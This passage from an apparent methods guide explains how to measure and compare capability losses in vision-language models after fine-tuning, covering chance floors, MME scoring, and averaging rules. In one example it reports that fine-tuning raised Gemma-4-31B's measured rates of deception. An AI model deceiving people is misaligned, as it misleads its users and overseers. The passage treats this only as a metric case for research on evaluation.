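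Scores can move in opposite directions even within one benchmark. With either full fine-tuning or LoRA, the model got worse at MMBench questions that compare the attributes of objects but better at those about physical relationships. The researchers attribute the improvement to the many relations described in the training data. Subtask scores are therefore worth checking when a benchmark reports them.

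### Checking with MMBench alone

Other studies check much less. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to recognise species of squirrels, damselflies, birds and insect pests, including species with few training pictures. They updated everything except the image encoder. To check general ability, they ran the English version of MMBench. The base model scored 77.5%, and the 12 modified models scored between 75.5% and 76.8%. Park and colleagues conclude that the models largely kept their general abilities with images and text.

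This check is good evidence against a general collapse. Such collapses do happen, and they are easy to detect. *Wake up for Touch! Mask-isolated Tactile Alignment Learning in MLLMs* (2026) describes training InternVL2.5-1B to interpret data from touch sensors. In the worst of six settings, any one of three benchmarks would have revealed the problem: MMBench fell from 70.7 to 2.1, MME from 1,950.5 to 48, and MMMU from 40.9 to 1.3.

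A drop of two points on MMBench doesn't rule out larger losses elsewhere. MMBench is multiple-choice, so it doesn't test whether the model still follows long instructions, holds a conversation or answers questions without a picture. Some of its questions are about text in images, but a loss on those would lower the total only slightly. Full fine-tuning on MMEVOKE lowered LLaVA-v1.5's MMBench score by 18.1% and its MIA-Bench score by 61.9%.

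The lack of tests with written answers is especially important here because Park and colleagues trained their models to reply with a species name, or with a list of labelled boxes for the pests, without any written reasoning. Training on similarly short labels badly damaged the written answers of Tang and colleagues' text models. The species-recognition models could have similar damage without much effect on their MMBench scores. Adding GSM8K and IFEval would have been an easy way to check.

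*OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning false rumours about footballers, also uses MMBench to measure general ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.4% originally and between 81.9% and 82.3% after five unlearning methods. The researchers used MMBench as a filter and reported only results in which general ability had not degraded too much, so these small drops are less reassuring than they look.

Some damage also did not show up in the MMBench score. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. On questions about players that the model was supposed to keep answering, its classification accuracy fell from 65.2% to 64.2%, but its score for written answers fell from 0.946 to 0.632. The MMBench score fell by only 0.4 points over the same step. These questions cover specialised knowledge, so the result doesn't prove a general loss of writing ability,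 but it is a reason to include written answers in the battery.

### Testing the language model without pictures

Researchers commonly run a text-only test by either extracting the language model and testing it by itself or running the whole vision-language model without an image. In both cases, the encoder and connector contribute nothing to the answer.

Tu and colleagues used extraction in 2023. Full fine-tuning on visual instructions lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 75.1% to 47.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and from 36.8% to 27.7% on MMLU. With LoRA, the average loss over five text benchmarks and four models was 0.17%. But some of the LoRA models may have kept their text abilities partly because they had learned little about pictures. LLaMA 2 with LoRA scored between 50.4% and 50.8% on the three parts of POPE, about what guessing would give.

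Some text scores rose, which is why Tu and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that visual training makes language models more truthful and ethical. After full fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 rose from 45.8% to 65.4% on a test of moral judgement. However, Vicuna, which had already had instruction training, fell from 45.4% to 29.3% on written answers in TruthfulQA. Training models on the text of the visual instructions without the pictures produced most of the same effect on truthfulness and ethics, so the pictures themselves explain little of the improvement.

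In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models. They extracted the language models from six released vision-language models and compared each with a related text-only model. On IFEval, five of the extracted models scored 1.8 to 9.6 percentage points lower than their text-only counterparts, and the sixth, from Molmo2-O, scored 18.7 points lower. The losses were concentrated in tasks with strict rules for the answer, including GSM8K when the model had to write out its reasoning. The models kept most of their knowledge, and their average loss in coding, long documents and advanced reasoning was much smaller.

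The text-only model in each pair may not be the exact version the developers started from, so other training could explain part of the gap. Choi and colleagues therefore compared two descendants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with further text training and the other with visual training. These are their score changes, in points, relative to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Further text training | Visual training |
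|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| GSM8K | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | −2.2 | −11.2 |

This suggests that visual training causes much of the loss, although the two models also differ in other ways. Text training can cause losses too. When Choi and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on text instructions alone, it lost about five points on IFEval.

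They trace the damage to a feature of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the other tokens while the model processes the current one. Many language models put a large share of this weight on a single early position, called an attention sink, and visual training can disrupt it. Choi and colleagues measure the strength of the sink before visual training as

S = median of log(a / (1 − a))

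where a is the share of attention that goes to the sink, and the median is over attention heads, layers and positions in the text. Models with a higher S lost less on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the six pairs and 0.88 across a wider set of 17. S takes seconds to compute, so it could help developers to choose a language model before they add vision. It can't replace the text tests afterwards. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 have the same reference model and therefore the same S, but one lost 5.4 points on IFEval and the other 1.8.

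Loss of text ability is common enough that developers routinely try to prevent it. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) describes mixing ordinary text into the visual training data as the typical solution. But the loss is not inevitable. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models pretrained with pictures from the start with matched models pretrained without visual content. The two groups had nearly the same average scores on 15 text benchmarks. The risk seems to come mainly from adding vision to a finished language model, as the developers of LLaVA and many later models did.

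Attempts to repair lost language ability need image tests as well as text tests. *LinguDistill* (2026) found that further ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the language ability of a small vision-language model. Using the original language model as a teacher did restore it, but the repaired model was worse than the ordinarily fine-tuned one at extracting information from documents. The researchers attribute this to the repaired model's tendency to correct text into fluent language when it should have copied it exactly. They tested only one model family, with 460 million parameters, and trained each variant once.

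*Staying VIGILant* (2026) includes a simple text-only control. After training a vision-language model to rely more on the picture, the researchers ran MMLU and GSM8K with the image input disabled. Both scores changed by less than 0.2 points, within the variation they found between random seeds. These benchmarks suit knowledge and arithmetic, but Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the control should include IFEval too.

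### Which tests to pair

Most image tests can have a text-only counterpart that requires a similar skill.

| Ability | With pictures | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | MMMU | MMLU |
| Mathematics | MathVista | GSM8K |
| Following instructions | MIA-Bench | IFEval |
| Conversation | MMDU | MT-Bench |
| Finding facts in a text | OCRBench | SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) |

If the MathVista score falls and the GSM8K score doesn't, the model has probably become worse at using the picture. If both fall, damage to the language model is a more likely explanation. If only GSM8K falls, evaluators who ran only image tests would have missed the loss. These patterns are only indications, since the paired benchmarks differ in difficulty and subject. Evaluators can get a closer comparison by typing out the information in a picture and asking the same question about the text.

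Basic perception can't be tested with a text-only version of the question, because a description of the picture would give away the answer. It is more useful to test the same visual skill in two answer formats, yes/no and multiple choice. Chen and colleagues found that the best and worst models at recognising things such as landmarks differed between MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench (an earlier, broader relative of SEED-Bench-2-Plus). The three benchmarks differ in pictures and scoring as well as format, so format may not be the only reason.

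A yes/no test can be misleading on its own. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot movements. The researchers take this as evidence that the training overwrote what the model needed to understand pictures. But a model that couldn't see would still get about half the questions right by guessing yes or no. A score near zero means that the model had almost stopped giving usable answers, so it doesn't show how much the model could still see.

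Chen and colleagues' benchmark, AbilityLens, already sorts questions from 11 older benchmarks by skill and format. For reading text, it has 40 yes/no questions from MME, 304 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 1,000 open questions from OCRBench. Forty yes/no questions are too few to detect a small loss, so an evaluator may have to write more. It is best to use the same pictures for the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, for example by asking whether a sign says "Exit" and then which of four words is on it.

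## What do zero, chance and full marks mean on each scale?

To interpret a score drop, an evaluator needs to know what a model with no ability would score. On some benchmarks that is zero, and on others it is a quarter or half of the full mark. MME is the most confusing of the common scales, because its four-digit scores look like counts of correct answers but are sums of percentages.

### How MME adds up its points

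Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, wrote two questions for every picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". They score each subtask by adding two percentages:

subtask score = accuracy + accuracy+

Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy+ is the percentage of pictures for which it answers both questions correctly, which is harder to do by guessing. Each can reach 100, so a subtask is worth up to 200 points.

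Two models with the same number of right answers can therefore get different scores. The subtask on reading text has 40 questions, two about each of 20 pictures. ImageBind-LLM and MMICL, two of the 30 models in the paper, both answered 24 correctly, an accuracy of 60%. But ImageBind-LLM got both questions right for only four pictures and MMICL for eight, so they scored 80 and 100 respectively.

Ten subtasks test perception, for a full mark of 2,000. The other four test what the paper calls cognition (common sense, arithmetic, translation and reading code), for another 800, which makes the total 2,800. Every subtask has the same weight, but some have 200 pictures and others only 20, so one question changes the score much more in the small subtasks.

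The MME total is a score out of 2,800 points, but it is easy to mistake for a count of correct answers. *Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way, although the paper lists only 2,373 questions. It reports a score of 2,327 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is 83% of the points. If that score were a count, the model would have answered 98% of the questions correctly.

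An OCRBench score is the number of right answers out of 1,000 questions, though some papers print it as a percentage. The score of 30.80 for LLaVA-v1.5 in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* presumably means 308 right answers.

### Reference points on MME

Four ways of answering give fixed or expected scores:

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Accuracy+ | Each subtask | Perception | Cognition | Total |
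|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a readable yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes", or always "no" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 25 | 75 | 750 | 300 | 1,050 |
| Always correct | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 |

A random guesser has a one in two chance of getting each question right and a one in four chance of getting both questions about a picture right. A model that always answers "yes" gets one question right for every picture but never both, so it has the same accuracy as the guesser but a lower score.

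PandaGPT had an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 0% on counting, position, colour and reading text, so it must have got exactly one question right for every picture. If all its replies were readable, it must have given the same answer to both questions about each picture.

GPT-4V scored 0 on recognising celebrities, probably because it refused to identify people, so the score doesn't measure how well it could recognise a face. Random answers would have earned it about 75 points, enough to move it from tenth to eighth place in perception.

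A model can also score far above chance overall but no better than chance on part of the test. The LLaVA model in the same paper scored 1,531 for perception but only 295 for cognition, where guessing gives 300. Its cognition score consisted of 127.9 points for common sense, 77.5 for translation, 47.5 for code and 42.5 for arithmetic. Guessing gives 75 points on each of these subtasks, so the last three could hardly reveal a loss of ability in this model. On the subtask that tests whether a model can recognise if an object is present, five models scored 195 out of 200, which means one wrong answer in 60. That left almost no room to show that any of them had improved.

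### Two scales under one heading

A column headed "MME" may give either the perception score or the total, which also includes cognition. In *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025), it gives the perception score, according to the caption, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 1,685. The same model scores 2,327 in Liu and colleagues' main table, where the column gives the total. Their appendix splits this into 1,715 for perception and 612 for cognition.

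Comparing scores from the two scales can make a model appear to have lost much of its ability when it has not. *Hallucination at a Glance* reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception score by 17 points, to 1,702. Compared with the other paper's base score of 2,327, that would look like a loss of 625 points, or 27%. Even on the perception scale, the two papers' scores for the unmodified model differ by 30 points, more than the reported gain. Evaluators are safer running the base model themselves than copying its score from elsewhere.

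Any score above 2,000 must be a total. The developers' report on *Qwen2-VL* (2024), for example, gives the 72-billion-parameter version a "cumulative score" of 2,482.7. Lower scores can be ambiguous, and the reader may have to infer the scale from other results.

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* reports a score of 1,865.56 for LLaVA-v1.5, which is almost certainly a total rather than a perception score. The highest perception score among the 30 models that Fu, Chen and colleagues tested was 1,621.66, and the LLaVA model they tested had a similar total of 1,827.

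*MMKU-Bench* probably reports only the perception part of MME. Its InternVL2.5 model scored 1,688.2 points before full fine-tuning and 1,090.6 after. In the study of touch sensors, the one-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 started with more points on MME (1,950.5) but scored much lower on MMMU (40.9 against 53.6). The weaker model could plausibly have the higher MME score if the touch-sensor study reported totals and *MMKU-Bench* reported perception scores.

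A score of 1,090.6 is 341 points above random guessing if it is MME's perception score, but would be only 41 points above if it were the total. In that case, the model would have lost nearly everything that MME can measure.

LLaVA-v1.5 fell even further. Full fine-tuning on recent news left it with 956.80 points, below the 1,050 expected from guessing. Lost knowledge alone doesn't explain such a score, because random guesses would score higher on average. Some of the fine-tuned model's replies didn't answer the question. Asked whether a picture showed C++ code, the original model answered "Yes", but the fine-tuned one wrote about a program running on a 1950s UNIVAC computer. Giving the same answer to both questions could also have contributed, since a model that always answers "yes" gets 700.

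A total below 700 means the model got fewer than half of the questions right, averaged over the subtasks. Bias towards "yes" or "no" can't cause that, so the model must be giving unreadable answers, or wrong ones more often than chance. The touch-sensor model, which ended with 48 points, had almost stopped giving correct yes/no answers.

### Reference points on other scales

The other common scales are simpler to calculate, but their floors differ just as much. All values below are percentages except the OCRBench counts and the judge's grades.

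| Scale | No readable answer | Random guessing | Same valid answer every time | Full mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, model writes a letter | 0 | 25 | About 25 | 100 |
| Four options, evaluator takes the most probable one | Cannot happen | 25 | About 25 | 100 |
| MMBench, four options in rotation | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 100 |
| POPE, accuracy | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| POPE, F1 | 0 | 50 | 66.7 for "yes", 0 for "no" | 100 |
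| Exact written answer (GSM8K) | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 100 |
| OCRBench | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule-checked instructions (IFEval) | Near 0 | No fixed value | Depends on the reply | 100 |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 1 | No fixed value | Depends on the reply | 10 |

The first column assumes that the scoring program marks an unreadable reply wrong. Some programs pick an option at random instead, so a model that gives only unreadable replies scores near chance rather than 0. This may explain strange results in *Actions as Language* (2025) for OpenVLA, a vision-language model trained to control robots. OpenVLA scored 0 on MME, OCRBench and MMStar (a multiple-choice test of visual understanding), but 26.3 on MMMU. It probably kept no college-level knowledge, since 26.3 is about what guessing among four options gives.

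**MMBench.** Evaluators usually ask each MMBench question several times, moving the options round by one place each time. Liu and colleagues explain that the model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. A question with four options has four versions, so the chance of guessing them all correctly is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. A model that always answers "A" is right in only one of the four versions and gets no credit. But a model that ignores the picture and picks the same answer text in every version would still get credit for about a quarter of the questions if its preferences were unrelated to the correct answers.

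MMBench scores therefore depend on consistency as well as knowledge. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), three fine-tuned models all scored higher on MMBench than the original. They gained 163 questions in total, counting each model's gains separately. The original had answered 148 of these correctly in some rotations but not all, so most of the gain seems to have come from more consistent choices. Likewise, a model that sees as well as before could score lower on MMBench because its choices have become less consistent.

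**POPE.** Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Some papers report F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present that it reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. If a model that used to score 87% lost its ability to process images and answered "yes" to everything, its F1 would fall by only 20 points. If it always answered "no", its recall and F1 would both be 0.

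The near-zero POPE score that *TwinBrainVLA* reports for Qwen3-VL after robot training has another possible explanation. If that score is an F1, the model could have given readable answers but said "no" to nearly every question.

The "Pope" column in *Hallucination at a Glance* lists precision, not accuracy or F1. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's precision from 96.29% to 97.52%. A model can raise its precision by saying "yes" only when it is very sure, even if it then misses more objects, so precision alone can't show that nothing was lost.

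**Written answers.** A model is unlikely to guess the answer to a GSM8K problem, so the floor is close to zero. On IFEval, a model can follow some instructions by accident. For example, the reply "ok" satisfies instructions to avoid commas, avoid capital letters or stay under any reasonable word limit. An evaluator can measure this floor by running one fixed reply through the checking program. Refusal tests are an extreme case, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusing harmful requests.

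These different floors make it harder to compare kinds of test. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that most of the loss after fine-tuning appeared on tests where the model writes its answer, including IFEval, code and mathematics. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA were fairly stable. The paper suggests that fine-tuning does more damage to a model's ability to produce valid answers. This is plausible, but the scales may exaggerate the contrast. If a model scored 70% on three tests and then lost the abilities behind all of them, its score would drop by about 70 points on a test with exact written answers, 45 on one with four options, and 20 on WinoGrande, which has two options.

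**Judges' grades.** A scale from 1 to 10 has no zero, and its midpoint is 5.5. In *OFFSIDE*, GPT-4o graded answers about footballers and was instructed to give 1 to completely incorrect or meaningless text. Yet one unlearning method has an average grade of 0.57, which is impossible if every grade is at least 1. GPT-4o may have given some grades below 1, or the researchers may have counted missing grades as zero. Checking the lowest grade in the data is safer than relying on the description of the scale.

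### When does "fell by half" mean anything?

A relative change depends on where zero is on the scale. A fall from 50% to 25% on GSM8K means the model solves half as many problems as before. The same fall on a four-option test means it now does no better than guessing. On MME's perception scale, a fall from 1,500 to 750 would also halve the score and leave the model at chance.

Saying that a model lost half its score is informative only if a model without the ability would score zero. Even then, the ratio compares numbers of correct answers, not amounts of skill. A model that loses the harder half of the GSM8K problems it used to solve isn't obviously "half as good at mathematics".

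Score drops that look equal can differ greatly once we account for the score expected from guessing. After full fine-tuning, LLaVA-v1.5's score fell by 15.4% on MMMU (from 28.6 to 24.2) and by 14.6% on POPE (from 86.9 to 74.2). Guessing gives roughly 25 on MMMU, so the model lost its small advantage over guessing there. If the POPE scores are accuracies, it kept about two-thirds of its advantage on that benchmark.

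Tang and colleagues report a more extreme example. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to classify US Supreme Court cases, it scored 25.6% on MMLU, and their repair raised this to 62.8%. The damaged model was only 0.6 points above chance, compared with 37.8 for the repaired model, so it would be misleading to divide the raw scores and conclude that the damaged model had 41% of the repaired model's knowledge. The damaged model may still have known a great deal, but almost none of that knowledge showed in its score.

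Random guessing isn't always the right floor either. *OFFSIDE* includes four-option questions about footballers and the transfer rumours around them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 49.4% of these correctly before training on the material and 64.4% afterwards. It probably knew some of the facts already, or could rule out implausible options. If unlearning removed exactly what the model had been taught, its score would return to 49.4%, not to the 25% expected from guessing. That would be a relative loss of only 23%, even though the model had lost everything it was taught. The judge's grades have a similar practical floor, because the untaught model averaged 3.67, well above the nominal minimum of 1.

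For image benchmarks, an evaluator can estimate this kind of floor by running the base model without the pictures. If the base model gets 40% of the questions right from the text alone, a modified model that scores 40% with the pictures may be getting no benefit from them.

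## How can losses on different scales be compared and combined?

There is no neutral exchange rate between a point on MME and a point on MMMU. To compare them, an evaluator picks two reference scores on each benchmark and measures the loss against the distance between them. Most published conversions have this form:

converted score = (s − a) / (b − a)

Here s is the model's score, a is the score that counts as zero, and b is the score that counts as one. If a is 0 and b is the full mark, the result is the share of the full mark. If a is the chance floor instead, the result is the chance-corrected score. Relative change is the loss divided by the base model's raw score.

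The choice of reference scores changes how a loss on one benchmark compares with a loss on another. It can't change which of two modified models lost more on the same benchmark, because it shifts and stretches all the scores on that benchmark alike. The table applies five measures to the two results for InternVL2.5 from Fu and colleagues. It assumes that their MME score covers only perception and that guessing on MMMU gives a score of 25%.

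| Measure of the loss | MME (1,688.2 to 1,090.6) | MMMU (53.6 to 52.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 597.6 | 1.5 | 398 |
| Share of the full mark | 29.9% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Relative to the base score | 35.4% | 2.8% | 13 |
| Change in chance-corrected score | 47.8 points | 2.0 points | 24 |
| Share of the margin above chance | 63.7% | 5.2% | 12 |

The loss on MME is larger by every measure, but conversion reduces the ratio between the two losses from 400 to between 12 and 24. When all the conversions give the same order, as they do here, the evaluator can say which loss is worse without choosing a conversion.

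### Full marks and starting scores

Expressing each score as a percentage of the full mark puts every benchmark on a scale that ends at 100. Jiang and colleagues seem to have done this with MME, which has a full mark of 2,800. They say only that they normalised the score, but their values for LLaVA-v1.5 (66.63 before training, 34.17 after full fine-tuning and 44.06 after LoRA) equal the raw totals in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* divided by 28. On this scale, the fall from 1,865.56 to 956.80 after full fine-tuning is 32.5 points.

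To express a loss as a percentage of the full mark, the evaluator has to know the right full mark. If the InternVL2.5 score were a total, its loss would be 21.3% of the full mark instead of 29.9%. Even with the right full mark, the scales have different floors, because random guessing earns 37.5 out of 100 on MME after division by 28 and almost nothing on GSM8K.

Relative change divides the difference by the base model's score:

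relative change = (modified score − base score) / base score

The main advantage of relative change is that any factor multiplying both scores cancels out. If a lenient judge raises every grade by 10%, the relative change stays the same. Thede and colleagues, who use relative change throughout CapTrack, argue that it makes their results less sensitive to the judge's calibration and the choice of questions. But if a judge adds half a point to every grade, the difference between the scores stays the same while the baseline rises, so the percentage change shrinks.

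Relative change also exaggerates losses from a low starting score. On MathVision, LLaVA-v1.5's scores are consistent with 400 right answers out of 3,040 before full fine-tuning and 363 after it. The loss is 1.2 percentage points, or 9.3% of the starting score. On POPE, where the model started at 86.87, a 1.2-point loss would be only 1.4% of the starting score. Near the top of a scale, relative change understates losses. A fall from 99% to 98% is a relative loss of about 1%, although the model makes twice as many mistakes.

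Wang and colleagues use a variant for the MMLU and MT-Bench scores of their model organisms:

capped ratio = min(modified score / base score, 1)

Because the ratio is capped at 1, a model organism that beats its base model still gets 1. This suits a check of how closely the organism resembles the base model. The cap also stops gains on one test from cancelling losses on another. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, for example, average 1.0 without the cap and 0.9 with it.

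Capping ratios at 1 biases the average downward when scores are noisy, because it reduces chance gains to 1 but leaves chance losses unchanged. Suppose a modification has no effect and the ratios are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average capped ratio is then 1 − 0.02/√(2π), or about 0.992. The evaluator would report a 0.8% loss that doesn't exist, and adding more benchmarks wouldn't remove it. Reporting the uncapped ratios as well lets readers see the gains that the cap hides.

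### Chance as the zero point

The chance-corrected score is

(score − chance floor) / (full mark − chance floor)

The formula above can be read as the share k of questions a model knows the answers to, if it guesses the rest. Such a model's expected score is k × full mark + (1 − k) × chance floor, and solving for k gives the formula.

On MME's total scale, the floor is 1,050, so the base LLaVA-v1.5 has (1,865.56 − 1,050) / 1,750, or 46.6%. After full fine-tuning it has −5.3%. To express the loss as a share of what the base model had, an evaluator can use

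share of the margin lost = (base score − modified score) / (base score − chance floor)

The values below, calculated from the paper's raw scores, show how much the conversion changes the impression a result gives. Replay, in the fourth row, is LoRA training with some of the model's pretraining data mixed in, equal in size to a tenth of the new data.

| Model | MME total | Divided by 28 | Relative loss | Chance-corrected score | Share of margin lost |
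|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,865.56 | 66.6 | – | 46.6% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 956.80 | 34.2 | 48.7% | −5.3% | 111.4% |
| LoRA | 1,233.54 | 44.1 | 33.9% | 10.5% | 77.5% |
| Replay with LoRA | 1,650.75 | 59.0 | 11.5% | 34.3% | 26.3% |
| MoELoRA | 1,732.47 | 61.9 | 7.1% | 39.0% | 16.3% |

The LoRA model lost a third of its score, which is more than three quarters of its margin over random guessing. The second figure better measures the loss of ability because it excludes the points that guessing would earn.

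Evaluators shouldn't round a negative value up to zero, because that would hide the format failures or biased answers behind it.

Chance correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Models often rule out some options, so k isn't exactly the share of questions they know. MME also complicates the correction by giving extra credit when both answers about a picture are right. The 46.6% is correct if the model either knows both answers about a picture or guesses both. If it instead knows answers independently of each other, and equally often in every subtask, the same score corresponds to about 52%.

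The share of the margin lost also becomes unstable when the base model is barely better than chance. LLaVA-v1.5 scored 28.6 on MMMU, about 3.6 points above chance. LoRA training lowered the score by 7.2 points, which would be a loss of 200% of the margin. That figure shouldn't go into any average. It is clearer to report that the model started close to chance and ended below it.

Where a scale has no fixed chance floor, the evaluator can put a measured practical floor into the formula or report the raw difference.

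Wang and colleagues correct one of their measures for chance but not another. They had a language model judge read pieces of reasoning and identify whether the organism or its base model wrote each one. If d is the share the judge got right, the organism's score is min(2(1 − d), 1). This corrects for chance because a judge that only guesses is right half the time, and the organism then scores 1. For MMLU, they use the plain capped ratio, which gives credit for guessing.

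### Other models as reference points

The two references can also be scores of real models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared versions of Beam, its first open-weight language model, during development. For each evaluation it chose a lower reference model, whose performance it wanted to match or exceed, and a stronger upper one as the current target:

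z = (s − f) / (h − f)

where f is the lower reference model's score and h the upper one's. A version that matches the lower reference gets 0, and one that matches the upper reference gets 1. Scores outside that range stay as they are.

For a retention test, an evaluator could set zero at the score of a smaller model from the same family and one at the base model's score. Suppose the smaller model scores 70, the base model 80 and the modified model 75. Then z is 0.5, so the modification removed half of the base model's advantage over the smaller one. Someone deciding which model to deploy may find this easier to interpret than a percentage. The method also works for judges' grades, which have no natural zero.

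Dividing by the gap between the two reference scores inflates the result when that gap is small. If the smaller model scored 79 instead of 70, the same five-point loss would give z = −4, and this one benchmark could dominate an average. The evaluator should therefore leave out benchmarks on which the two references barely differ. The results also depend on which models serve as references. Reflection AI updated the upper reference as stronger models became available, and it warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only within one set of references. Its confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in the reference scores.

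Domingues and colleagues use the base model as zero and the worst possible result as one. They measure how often a model misbehaves, so a higher rate r is worse:

share of headroom used = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A model that already misbehaves often has less room to get worse. The formula adjusts for this, but the adjustment can make a moderate change look dramatic. Averaged over 13 training datasets, Gemma-4-31B's value for deception was 0.425. The models' rates of deception before fine-tuning were between 0.46 and 0.70, so this corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. For a behaviour that the base model never showed, the same value would mean a rise of 42.5 points. Domingues and colleagues warn of this and publish the base rates and raw differences so that readers can check.

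The same idea works for gains in accuracy, where a rise from 90% to 95% closes half of the remaining distance to 100%. It works badly for losses, because a fall from 95% to 90% would count as −100% and a fall from 50% to 45% as only −10%.

### A large test statistic doesn't mean a large loss

Some evaluators divide the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. The result measures how strong the evidence for a change is, which depends on the number of questions. It is therefore not a reliable way to compare the size of losses across benchmarks, even though it has no units.

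If a score falls from 80% to 78% on a test with 1,000 questions, the drop is about 1.1 standard errors, treating the two runs as independent. On a test with 100,000 questions, the same two-point drop is about 11 standard errors. Ranking benchmarks by the number of standard errors would therefore push longer tests toward the top, even if the model lost no more on them. That number belongs alongside the size of the loss and can't replace it.

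### Averaging twelve losses

After converting the scores, many evaluators combine them into one number. The MMEVOKE results are a good test of the available rules, because two of the training methods caused similar amounts of damage in different places. These are the relative losses, calculated from the raw scores in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*:

| Benchmark | Base score | Full fine-tuning | Replay with LoRA | MoELoRA |
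|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1,865.56 | 48.7% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| MMBench | 64.60 | 18.1% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 38.78 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| OCRBench | 30.80 | 8.8% | 7.1% | 34.7% |
| ScienceQA | 69.83 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| MMMU | 28.60 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| MIA-Bench | 66.33 | 61.9% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| MMDU | 26.37 | 50.6% | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| MathVista | 25.50 | 3.1% | 1.2% | −1.2% (a gain) |
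| MathVision | 13.16 | 9.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| POPE | 86.87 | 14.6% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| HallusionBench | 21.76 | 57.4% | 17.7% | 15.0% |

Replay lost less on six benchmarks and MoELoRA lost less on the other six. Which method looks better overall depends on the rule:

| Rule for combining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay with LoRA | MoELoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw difference | 84.9 | 62.1 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
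| Mean difference, MME divided by 28 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Mean relative loss | 25.9% | 25.7% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Median relative loss | 16.7% | 19.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Loss in geometric mean | 29.4% | 28.5% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| Mean of seven family means | 30.2% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Worst single benchmark | 61.9% | 59.7% | 26.8% | 34.7% |

The mean raw difference is useless here. Under full fine-tuning, MME accounts for 909 of the 1,019 points lost across the twelve benchmarks (89%), so the average is little more than the MME result. Dividing MME scores by 28 reduces that share to 23%. MIA-Bench then contributes the most, at 29%, because of a real loss of 41 points.

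The paper ranks the methods by mean relative loss, with Replay first and MoELoRA second. Without OCRBench, the order would reverse, with a mean loss of 5.9% for MoELoRA and 6.8% for Replay. Using relative losses also gives the benchmarks unequal weights that nobody chose. One point on MathVision moves the average 6.6 times as much as one point on POPE, because the base model scored so much lower on MathVision.

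The **median** reverses the order because MoELoRA's damage is concentrated in OCRBench and MMDU. With twelve benchmarks, the median is the average of the sixth and seventh values, so the five largest losses could all rise to 100% without changing it. MoELoRA's median would still be 2.7% if its OCRBench score had fallen to zero. The median describes the typical benchmark well, but it is a poor headline figure for a retention battery, which is meant to find damage wherever it occurs.

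**Geometric mean.** The geometric mean of twelve scores is the twelfth root of their product. It has the advantage of treating ratios symmetrically. If one score halves and another doubles, the geometric mean stays the same, whereas the relative changes of −50% and +100% average to a gain of 25%. It also puts more weight on severe losses, which is often desirable, but a single score near zero can distort it. If Qwen3-VL's near-zero POPE score after robot training were one of twelve results and the other eleven hadn't changed, the mean relative loss would be 8.3%, but the geometric mean would fall by 47%, making a format failure on one test look like the loss of half the model's abilities.

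**Averages within families.** Reflection AI averages evaluations within each category, such as instruction following or safety, and then averages the categories:

overall score = average over categories of (average z within the category)

Averaging losses within each family of similar tests, then across families, keeps a large family from dominating the result. For Tang and colleagues' contract-clause model, giving tests with supplied answers and tests with written answers equal weight would raise the average loss from 10.6 points to almost 20. The weights depend on how the evaluator groups the tests. In the MMEVOKE results, MIA-Bench and MMDU are each the only test in their family, so each gets a seventh of the weight instead of a twelfth. The evaluator should fix the families before seeing any modified model's scores.

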